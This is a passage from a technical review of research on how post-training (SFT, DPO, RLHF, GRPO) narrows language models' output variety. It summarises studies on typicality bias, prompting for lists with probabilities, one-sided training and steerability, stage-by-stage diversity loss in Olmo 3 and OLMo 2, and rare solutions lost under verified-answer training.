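These values can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per unit of average log probability corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. At β = 20, γ is then about 1.11, rather than the 12.4 that using 0.57 directly would give, and two equally good answers that start at odds of 30 to 1 end at about 44 to 1. At β = 1,000, a setting some developers use, γ is 6.7 and the rarer answer effectively disappears. The measured bias could therefore cause severe collapse when the KL penalty is very weak, but at moderate pressure it would have a modest effect on replies of this length.

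Two correct replies can also differ in quality. One may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability because its training data included a lot of competent prose. Some of the measured "bias" could therefore be a justified preference for better replies.

In a second test, which has the same difficulty, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and on which of four preference datasets was used. This shows that typical text tends to win, but the test did not match the replies on quality at all, and in one dataset GPT-4, rather than people, chose the winners.

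Zhang and colleagues did not train one model on biased preferences and another on corrected ones, so their case that the bias causes mode collapse rests on the theory and on these correlations. The bias cannot be the only cause, since Qwen2.5-3B collapsed onto a single number even though no raters were involved.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one joke. A ready-made version of the prompt tells the model to sample at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.

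The argument for this starts from the worst case, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If a user asks for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke every time. It also gives the same list whenever the user asks for five, but by picking from that list at random, the user can get any of five different jokes. If the list includes probabilities, the user can pick in proportion to them and, in principle, reproduce the base model's mixture of common and rare jokes. The proof shows that a single reply could contain all this information if the stated probabilities are right, but not that a trained model will write such a reply.

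In practice, the prompt increased variety. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 replies per prompt from a range of commercial and open models and scored the replies by semantic distance, with a maximum score of 100.

| Task | One reply at a time | Plain list of five | List with probabilities | Reasoning first, then list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
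| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

The list with probabilities was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single replies. Asking for a plain list accounted for most of that gain: about 60 per cent for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly 90 per cent for jokes. In human ratings of jokes, the list also made most of the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters scored pairs of jokes at 1.83 for single replies, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems and stories, the probabilities raised the human ratings more than the list did.

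Average quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed little. Single poems scored 61.9, and poems from a list with probabilities scored 61.0. Scores fell from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Some models changed more. GPT-4.1's poetry score dropped from 68.6 to 63.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 65.6 to 73.4 when it reasoned first. Larger models generally gained more variety. Very long lists lowered quality.

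The extra variety helped in at least one practical test. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Qwen's average score on three mathematics tests was 26.1 per cent with problems written one at a time, 30.5 with plain lists and 32.7 with lists that included probabilities. The method did not reduce factual accuracy, and refusals of harmful requests fell by less than one percentage point.

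The clearest sign that trained models can still produce some of the variety they seem to have lost comes from Tulu 3, a model family whose developers published its intermediate stages. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity of 22.5 per cent when prompted for single replies. This fell to 5.3 per cent after direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the same DPO model reached about 15 per cent, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level, when prompted for a list of replies with probabilities. The score does not show whether the recovered replies were the same ones the base model used to give.

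### Stated probabilities and missing states

When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it said California 95 times and named only two different states. With the new prompt, which asked for 20 answers at a time, California came up five times and the model named 20 states. The 100 answers came from five lists, so if each list contained 20 different states, as the prompt intends, all five contained the same 20. The other 30 states never appeared.

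Across 40 questions of this kind, single replies covered 10 per cent of the valid answers, plain lists 64 per cent and lists with probabilities 67 per cent. Asking for further lists in the same conversation raised coverage to 71 per cent. Asking for very improbable answers stopped working at probability thresholds below 0.01, where models often returned nothing.

The probabilities are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an example that gives California 25 per cent, Alaska 17, Maine 15, Vermont 12 and South Dakota 11. These add up to 80 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for the other 45 states, including Texas and New York.

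They also ran a direct check, which they call a proof of concept. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer to "Name a US state" with its probability, and compared the results with how often each state occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14 and 0.15, against 0.44 for a list of all 50 states weighted equally, so the stated probabilities carry some information. But RedPajama is only a stand-in for these models' undisclosed training data, and a model could get close to the web frequencies just by knowing which states are large.

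Zhang and colleagues also varied what the number was supposed to mean, asking for a percentage, a confidence score, or a perplexity, for which a lower number means a more likely reply. No version was clearly best. This suggests that asking for numbers mainly prompts the model to spread out its answers, and that variety can increase even if the numbers are inaccurate. Anyone who wants to use them as real probabilities, for instance to estimate how many people hold an opinion, would need much better evidence that they are accurate.

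### Training towards one side on purpose

Naming more states is a mild test of whether rarer answers survive training, because nobody trained the models to avoid particular states such as Wyoming. Dierking and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute and Harvard, ran a much harsher test by training models to take one side of a disagreement, then measuring default collapse and steerability. Default collapse is the tendency to take that side when the prompt does not specify one. Steerability is the ability to take the other side when told to. A recipe assistant that suggests meat dishes by default is still fully steerable if it switches as soon as the user says they are vegan.

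The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each. They cover social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the team trained a separate copy of a model towards each end, or pole, which makes twelve runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the remaining 1,536. The test set included every question about work and family, so the team could see whether the effect spread to new topics.

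The team trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on the chosen answers with SFT. It also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. It increased the pressure by training for longer and, in DPO and RLHF, also by weakening the KL penalty. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions.

The table shows Llama 3.1's results on the test questions, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column shows the effect of a repair that trained the model to recognise which answer fits a stated view.

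| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions (multiple choice) | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in free text (7 = fully, 4 = not at all) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default starts at 50 per cent because each dimension has one run towards each pole. Steerability had fallen to 27 per cent after only 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The effect also spread to the unseen topics, where the models chose the trained side 99 per cent of the time and remained steerable on only 1 per cent of questions.

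### The same models could still write the other answer

The multiple-choice results overstated the loss. When Dierking and colleagues removed the options and asked for a few sentences supporting the side the models had been trained against, the models usually still complied. An AI judge scored these texts on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores favor the requested side. The score was 6.28 before training, 4.89 shortly before the end, and 5.12 at the end. When the score was 4.89, the models picked the trained option under both instructions on almost every multiple-choice question, but their sentences still favored the requested side on average.

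DPO showed most clearly that a model can almost always default to one side and still be steerable to the other when the pressure is low. When the prompt gave no direction, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost always, at every level of pressure. It remained steerable on more than 80 per cent of questions at β = 0.5, but on fewer than 25 per cent at β = 20.

Under RLHF, the default moved little at β = 5 and reached about 90 per cent at β = 50 and above. Steerability in multiple choice fell faster at higher β. In free text the order was, if anything, reversed, with steerability ending at 4.31 for models trained at β = 10 and 5.38 for those trained at β = 1,000. All of them became less steerable during training, so the length of training mattered more here than the KL penalty.

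Disagreement among raters gave surprisingly little protection. Dierking and colleagues simulated a 75 to 25 split among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. At β = 1,000 the default reached 93 per cent, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned which side usually won and scored that side higher on nearly every question, including those where the training label favoured the minority. With a 55 to 45 split, the default still reached 70 per cent.

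The RLHF figures are less reliable than those for SFT. In multiple choice, the team compared the probabilities of the letters A and B as the model's next token, but after RLHF the models often put most of their probability on other tokens. At β = 10, the two letters together received only 13 per cent. For SFT, the team could check the result on six runs that still put at least 80 per cent on the letters, and steerability in those runs was at most 0.9 per cent. The team trained only once per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

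Dierking and colleagues deliberately imposed a one-sided signal, whereas real post-training combines many aims. The most complete collapse came from SFT, which is not outcome feedback. The experiment therefore shows what sustained one-sided training can do, whatever form the signal takes. SFT does not necessarily narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than their training examples, depending on the model and the data, and that further fine-tuning moves them closer to the examples in both cases.

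### Failing to recognise the answer

A model may fail to take the other side because it can no longer identify which option belongs to that side, or because it can but still answers as it was trained to. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one pole and asked only which of the two options matched it, making clear that the question was not about the model's own view. As with steerability, the model had to be right for both poles.

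Recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent as steerability declined. Given these totals, the model must also have failed to recognise the right option in at least 89 per cent of the final steering failures. In the rest, it recognised both sides' answers but did not give the requested one.

Recognition and steerability are clearly related, but two results complicate this explanation. Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent it followed the instructions without passing the test. And when the team repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent even though recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

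To repair the collapsed SFT models, the team trained them further on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles and no instructions to take a side. Steerability returned to 95 per cent, and to 93 or 94 per cent on work and family, while the models still chose the trained side by default 90 per cent of the time. On the political questions, steerability rose to 66 per cent, well above its starting level.

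This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had blocked the knowledge rather than erased it. But Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition questions are worded much like the steering instructions, so the models may have learned a closely related task from scratch. The repair also had side effects. In one run only 21 per cent of the free-text answers were usable, and in another the default dropped to 35 per cent.

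### Setting the mix of opinions in advance

The recognition repair leaves the one-sided default in place. For questions on which a developer wants several views to appear, Dierking and colleagues propose a change to the training objective itself. The developer chooses a target q, such as half the replies for each side, and training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) · KL(p ‖ q)

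where p is the actual mix of views in the model's replies and η sets how loosely it has to match the target. At the optimum, the share of each view s is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w, with w = β/(β + η)

where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Within each view, the best-rated ways of expressing it remain the most common.

In the example where 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A, ordinary RLHF at β = 10 raised A's share from half to about 98 per cent. With an even target and η = 1, A's share is 59 per cent and approaches 60 per cent as β rises further. The less popular view can still become very rare with a looser η or a larger gap in reward, but raising β alone no longer eliminates it.

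The practical version, stance-distribution matching, has an AI judge place each reply on a seven-point scale between the two poles, and rewards replies that bring the mix closer to the target. Estimating the mix for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools replies across prompts on the same subject. A model can then meet the target by always favouring the group on one question and always favouring the individual on another, so someone who asks the same question repeatedly might still get the same view every time.

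In two trial runs with a small Llama model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target for another. The distance from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, while the rewarded dimension became as one-sided as usual. In the second run, most of the improvement came from fewer neutral answers. They did not test whether models trained this way remain steerable.

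### Rare answers that depend on how one asks

The two studies got different results from models that had been trained very differently. Zhang and colleagues restored much of the lost variety by changing the prompt, while Dierking and colleagues gave emphatic instructions and got the other side's option less than 1 per cent of the time. The models that Zhang and colleagues prompted had learned many things at once, and no one had deliberately taught them to reject the rarer jokes and states. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 for three passes over the same few hundred questions per dimension, always with the same side as the right answer. Lighter one-sided training, such as DPO at β = 0.5, gave a result much closer to that of Zhang and colleagues, with a narrow default but the alternatives still available on request.

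The form of the request also mattered in both studies. Dierking and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions, and the loss carried over almost completely to new topics in the same format but only partly to free text. Claude 4 Sonnet named two states when asked for one at a time and 20 when asked for a list. Janus had seen the same dependence on the prompt in text-davinci-002. A model may readily give an answer to one kind of prompt that it never gives to another, so failure on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model has lost the answer. Some answers may be lost, since a third of Tulu 3's original diversity did not return, but a prompting experiment cannot distinguish a lost answer from one that needs an untried prompt.

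An answer that the model gives only on request may be of little use to someone in a rare situation. In both studies, the person writing the prompt knew that other answers existed and asked for them, but a patient with an unusual illness usually does not know this. Advice models have a similar gap because they encode when a user needs to be challenged but seldom challenge the user.

More variety does not by itself make models much better at predicting what a particular person will do. Zhang and colleagues also had models play people being asked for a small donation to charity, and gave each model the profile of a real participant. With the new prompt, the models produced more refusals and more unusual amounts. This made the spread of donations much more realistic, and the largest gap between the simulated and real distributions fell from 0.39 to 0.20. But the average error for individual participants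 hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.63.

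## Tracing lost variety through the training stages of Olmo 3

Prompting a finished model can bring back rarer answers, but it cannot show which training stage made them rare. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would not separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from the effects of later stages. In April 2026 a research team therefore measured where variety is lost, using the models that Ettinger and colleagues released from successive stages of Olmo 3's training.

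### Three routes from one base model

The team compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. The Think line learns to write out long reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct line learns to give short, direct replies. Both lines go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues made the RL-Zero models without SFT or DPO, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model with rewards for mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or a general mix.

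Each model wrote 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The tasks ranged from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions about values. The team measured the variety of word sequences, the semantic distance between replies, how much replies contradicted one another, and the Vendi score. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct replies, calculated from how similar the replies are without first sorting them into kinds.

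The table gives the average change in semantic distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score necessarily shows much the same pattern, because it is calculated from the same similarities. The base model averaged about 3.4 distinct replies per prompt, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 1.8.

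The other two measures gave different results. Contradiction between replies fell by only about a tenth in the Think line, and the variety of word sequences rose from an average of 0.43 in the base model to 0.58. On story prompts it rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Probably the base model repeats phrases within a reply but takes each reply in a different direction, whereas the finished model writes fluent, varied prose that keeps making the same points. This is roughly the reverse of what Shypula and colleagues found for preference training. The percentages in the table therefore measure only the loss of variety in meaning, as one embedding model represents it.

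### What this does to the case against outcome feedback

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's semantic variety on average, though outcome feedback was their only post-training. Ettinger and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the models near the base model. In theory, models should narrow most under these conditions, so the result suggests that outcome feedback alone is not enough to cause the collapse. Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety occurred during SFT, before any outcome feedback began.

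Other papers also link the loss of variety to SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on worked solutions raises models' single-attempt accuracy but quickly lowers pass@k, which later reinforcement learning does not restore. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of semantic variety to fine-tuning examples that are much more uniform than the pretraining text.

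Outcome feedback looks worse in the Instruct line. DPO and reinforcement learning together accounted for 28 of the 66 points that the Instruct model lost, or 45 per cent of what remained after SFT. That fits the large drop after SFT in the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues. The averages also hide some large swings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Instruct model lost 39 points at SFT, regained 21 at DPO and then lost 37 during reinforcement learning.

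Even within RL-Zero, the loss of variety depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for code that passes its tests kept 88 per cent. The team suggests that more specific rewards narrow the replies more. There were too few versions of each kind to establish this, but it is worth testing.

### How varied were the examples?

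The team attributes the difference between Think and Instruct to the breadth of their SFT data, since training on similar examples produces similar replies. The Think examples came largely from two related teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. On this account, DPO had little effect on Think's variety because SFT had already removed most of it. Instruct kept more of its variety through SFT and then lost it during DPO.

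The account is plausible, but the two lines are not a clean comparison because they share a training stage. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which traces the energy used to develop Olmo 3, the Instruct line goes through the Think line's SFT stage before its own SFT, because this improved its mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

This changes the meaning of the 38-point loss. If Instruct began from something close to the released Think checkpoint, it started its own SFT with about 38 per cent of the base model's variety and finished with about 62 per cent. A second round of SFT, on broader examples, would then have increased variety by about 24 points. That would be better evidence that the data matters than the team's comparison, and it would also mean that further SFT can restore variety lost during SFT.

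The apparent recovery differed greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, semantic distance rose from 0.054 in the Think SFT model to 0.132 in the Instruct model, close to the base model's 0.146. Accuracy fell from 76 to 56 per cent, so some of the added variety came from wrong answers, though the distance among correct answers also doubled. On questions about values, semantic distance rose only from 0.100 to 0.141, far below the base model's 0.408.

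The Think and Instruct lines also differed in other ways. Only the Think models reason before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted the Instruct preference data to encourage concise replies, which could by itself make replies more alike and may account for part of the 23 points lost at DPO. To isolate the effect of the data, someone would have to train two copies of one model, one on broad examples and one on narrow examples, and keep everything else the same. The finished Instruct model was slightly less varied than the finished Think model, so broader data did not preserve much variety in the end.

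### Losing mistakes and losing alternatives

Some of the lost variety is just mistakes. To separate that part out, the team measured semantic distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 replies and among only the correct ones. If variety falls just as much among the correct replies, training has removed correct alternatives.

The results depend heavily on the task:

| Task | All replies, base → Think | Correct replies only, base → Think |
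|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 |

On IFEval, variety fell about 95 per cent as much among correct replies as among all replies, so hardly any of the narrowing came from removing failures. An IFEval prompt might ask for a text with a fixed number of paragraphs, which leaves many ways to comply, and the trained model uses fewer of them. On the programming problems in MBPP, the figure is about 65 per cent. On those in HumanEval, it is below 10 per cent, which means that nearly all the lost variety consisted of programs that did not work. The figure for mathematics is in between, with more than half of the loss occurring among correct answers.

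These shares are less precise than they appear. The correct-only score requires at least two correct replies to a problem. The base model meets that requirement on fewer problems than the trained models do, so its score comes from a different and probably easier set. This mismatch is worst on HumanEval, where the base model rarely produces a correct reply.

The kind of variety lost also matters. All correct answers to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, so the fall in the effective number of correct replies, from 1.7 to 1.3, means that the model sets out its working in fewer ways. With less variety, majority voting, which picks the most common of several answers, barely helps. Voting over 16 replies raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. However, Think was already right 93 per cent of the time, and few users would prefer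 a more varied model that needs 16 attempts to reach 80 per cent.

TruthfulQA is the task closest to the problem of rare cases, because its questions invite a popular misconception and the usual answer is wrong. Majority voting lowered every model's score on it. The base model produced a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 19.3 per cent for the finished Think model and 19.6 per cent for the finished Instruct model. The RL-Zero models stayed between 27.5 and 30.6 per cent. On this task, post-training with SFT and DPO removed correct answers that went against the common one, while reinforcement learning alone did not. All the models scored only around 10 per cent on a single attempt, which suggests that the marking may have missed some correct answers in unexpected wording.

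### Questions about values

One of the steepest falls in variety was on PRISM, a collection of prompts about subjective and culturally varied topics. Both finished models kept 22 per cent of the base model's semantic variety, while RL-Zero kept 95 per cent. The effective number of replies dropped from 4.6 in the base model to 1.6 in the finished models.

There is no answer key for such questions, so the team could not separate bad replies from good alternatives. Some of the lost variety was certainly not worth keeping, since a judge model preferred the finished Think model's reply to the base model's 94 per cent of the time, and base models often ramble or miss the question. Semantic distance also cannot identify which opinions were lost. A model might keep every main position but write in one style, or vary its style while holding a single opinion. The measure also does not capture the direction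 of a change, such as the shift towards reassurance in Olmo 3's advice.

Embedding measures may also miss losses of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and types of opening in model-written stories had become more uniform, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. RL-Zero's stories kept all of the base model's semantic variety by the team's measure, but their arcs and openings could still have become more uniform.

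### Switching off the written reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because they reason first. Sixteen lines of reasoning about one question could start in different places and still reach the same conclusion. An experiment tested this by making the Think models answer without writing out any reasoning.

Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 77 to 49 per cent in algebra and from 88 to 56 per cent on HumanEval, but variety changed little on most tasks. On PRISM, semantic distance was 0.091 with reasoning and 0.102 without. The paper concludes that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that changing the generation format cannot undo it.

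This conclusion leaves out an exception for summaries. With reasoning off, semantic distance doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and more than doubled for one of the two sets of news summaries. The summaries were also much worse. Those of Reddit posts beat the reference summary 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when the model reasoned. For this task, then, reasoning did make the replies more alike, at least partly by making them better.

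### Is RL-Zero's 93 per cent too good?

The inference from RL-Zero holds only if reinforcement learning changed the models substantially, because a model that has learned almost nothing will keep almost all its variety. By the team's scores, the RL-Zero models had not gained much on several tasks. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct, and a judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

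A later test makes this more puzzling. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the mathematics-trained RL-Zero model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It scored 84.9 per cent, up from 52.3 for the base model. In the April study, the same RL-Zero model got 49 per cent of the algebra problems right and the base model got 48. MATH-500 includes algebra, so some of the gain of more than 30 points should have appeared in the April study too.

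The most likely explanation is the prompt. Kou and colleagues found that training had raised the model's use of "wait" on GSM8K from 4.6 to 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens. On a different test, using a standard format that first shows the model several worked examples, the rate was 0.2. A trained habit can apparently almost disappear when the prompt looks unfamiliar. If the April team's prompts had this effect, RL-Zero was behaving largely like the base model during their measurements, so its variety would have been close to the base model's. Neither paper makes this connection, and rerunning the diversity test with the prompt format used in training would show whether it is correct.

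The April results are mixed. A later RL-Zero model trained on code solved about two-thirds of HumanEval problems, while the base model solved fewer than one in five. Its overall semantic distance was 0.439, slightly higher than the base model's 0.411. Among correct programs alone, the distance was lower, at 0.071 against 0.123, although a comparison of the programs' structure showed hardly any difference. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the RL-Zero model trained with general rewards beat the base model in 77 per cent of comparisons but kept only about half its variety. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve a model substantially without narrowing all its replies, but where it most clearly improved answers to ordinary requests, it also made them less varied.

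An average distance also cannot show whether particular unusual solutions have gone, which takes a count of distinct correct ones.

### Other limits of the comparison

The order of the stages was not randomised. SFT always came first, so it had the most variety to remove, and the effect of DPO clearly depended on what SFT had left. DPO might have removed far more than the 4 points Think lost at that stage if it had been applied directly to the base model, so the result does not show that DPO is harmless.

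Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of the base model's pretraining. Kou and colleagues observed the effect in the model's use of "wait", which rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens at that point. The table sets the base model's score at 100 per cent, so it doesn't show any variety lost during that part of pretraining.

Sampling temperature is a smaller concern. The team ran every model at 0.6, which made the base model's replies about 11 per cent less varied in meaning than at its recommended setting of 1.0. Running the base model at 1.0 would therefore have made the losses in Think and Instruct look somewhat larger.

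The results are also limited evidence about the effects of feedback from people. For Think's DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred reply in each pair from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, without asking anyone which was better. For some of the Instruct pairs, a language model judged the replies. In Think's reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and another model graded the responses. If human raters favour familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, Olmo 3 would have picked up that preference only indirectly, through other models.

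### The same order in OLMo 2

The stages rank similarly in a separate measurement of the previous generation, OLMo 2. For *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten replies per prompt from OLMo-2-7B as a base model and after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Their measure uses a separate base model instead of embeddings. The model processes the ten replies one after another, in many different orders, and the score depends on how hard the last reply is to predict from the other nine. If the replies repeat one another, the last is easy to predict. Random gibberish would always be hard to predict, so they multiply the result by a coherence score, which is low for text to which the base model assigns low probability.

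| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, everyday instructions (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench, open-ended requests (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the first set and a little under two-thirds on the second. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and RLVR for 5 per cent or less. These percentages can't be compared with those for Olmo 3 because the two scales behave differently, but the stages rank in the same order as in the Instruct line. Because such different measures agree, the large drop at SFT is unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding model.

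The preference data also differed. For OLMo 2, the developers collected replies from a varied pool of models and had a language model judge them, which is closer to ordinary preference feedback than pairing a strong model with a weak one. DPO still removed less variety than SFT had.

This test also has limits. Khoriaty and colleagues cut replies off at 100 tokens and then trimmed them to equal length for each prompt, so the test measures variety in how replies begin more than in how long answers develop. They also had to drop 111 of the 300 prompts because some replies were too short. OLMo 2 went through its stages in the usual order, so SFT again had the first chance to remove variety. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter models, whereas *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that the loss from fine-tuning gets worse as models grow.

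## Rare correct solutions under training on verified answers

The loss of particular solutions is easiest to study under RLVR, because a program checks every answer and, for some problems, can also tell one correct solution from another. In theory, RLVR leaves equally rewarded solutions in their original proportions, but training uses small samples, which may not contain the rare ones.

### Learning from a group of answers

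Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each problem, the model writes a group of N answers, and a program gives each answer a reward Rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of each answer, which compares it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

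Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It stops adjusting an answer's probability once that has moved by a set amount, often 20 per cent. The model then writes new groups of answers, and the process repeats.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single correct answer among eight is reinforced more strongly, with an advantage of 2.65. When seven are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.38.

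If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. GRPO also treats eight copies of one correct solution exactly like eight different correct solutions.

### The chance of missing a rare solution

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 50 per cent of the time and by a rare method 2 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 48 per cent. The chance that a group of N answers does not include the rare method is 0.98^N. Some of those groups contain only the common method, with probability 0.50^N, or only wrong answers, with probability 0.48^N, and these cause no update. The chance that the model updates on this problem without having sampled the rare method is therefore

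0.98^N − 0.50^N − 0.48^N

The probability that a group of N answers changes the model but lacks the rare method is 0.48 at N = 2, peaks at 0.86 at N = 6, and then falls to 0.84 at N = 8, 0.52 at N = 32 and 0.08 at N = 128. A group of two almost never includes the rare method, but about half the time both answers earn the same reward and the model doesn't change. With eight answers, nearly every group changes the model, and most groups still lack the rare method. The probability is low at N = 128 because groups that large usually include it.

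Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the general formula. If τ is the probability of the rare solution and μ the probability of any correct answer, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

which gives the example above when τ = 0.02 and μ = 0.52. They also show why such an update can do harm. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the correct answers in the group takes probability from other answers, which can include correct ones that the group missed. The total probability of being correct can then rise while the rare method becomes rarer.

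To see whether group size matters in real training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with groups of different sizes. The table shows their results next to the chance from the example. The other tasks cover science questions, logic and following instructions.

| Answers per group | Chance of missing, in the example | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
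| Before training | – | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |

Maths pass@256 was lowest at eight answers per group, close to the peak in the example. The match is only qualitative because the true shares differ between problems and change during training. With two answers per group, the model solved more maths problems in 256 attempts after training than before, so training does not always reduce coverage. On the other tasks, coverage fell at every group size.

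Plyusov and colleagues also collected correct solutions that the original model seldom wrote and measured how much less probable training made them. The solutions' negative log-probability rose by 0.19 with groups of two, 0.68 with groups of eight and 0.52 with groups of 32, which is roughly the pattern the formula predicts.

### Giving less weight to problems that are going well

Their correction, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight gets 0.35 of its normal weight, and a group with one correct answer gets 0.94. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent in maths and from 55.9 to 63.3 per cent on the other tasks. Ordinary GRPO needed groups of 32, which take four times as much sampling, to do about as well. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, the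 average gain was about four points, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy in maths.

The weight depends only on how many answers were correct, so it does not specifically favour rare solutions. Plyusov and colleagues also tried a simpler change, keeping ordinary GRPO but lowering the learning rate so that each step changed the model less. This had nearly as large an effect in maths, raising pass@256 to 69.2, but on the other tasks pass@256 reached only 57.9, well short of F-GRPO.

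A fall in pass@k means that a model no longer solves some problems at all. It does not measure how many ways of solving the other problems the model has lost. In a maze experiment, pass@k fell during training even though each maze had only one accepted route, so there were no alternatives for training to remove. Across group sizes, the models trained with GRPO ended at 65.6 to 75.8 per cent on one attempt and 67.3 to 76.9 per cent on 256 attempts, so the extra 255 attempts added very little.

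### Rare proofs that earned a reward and gained little

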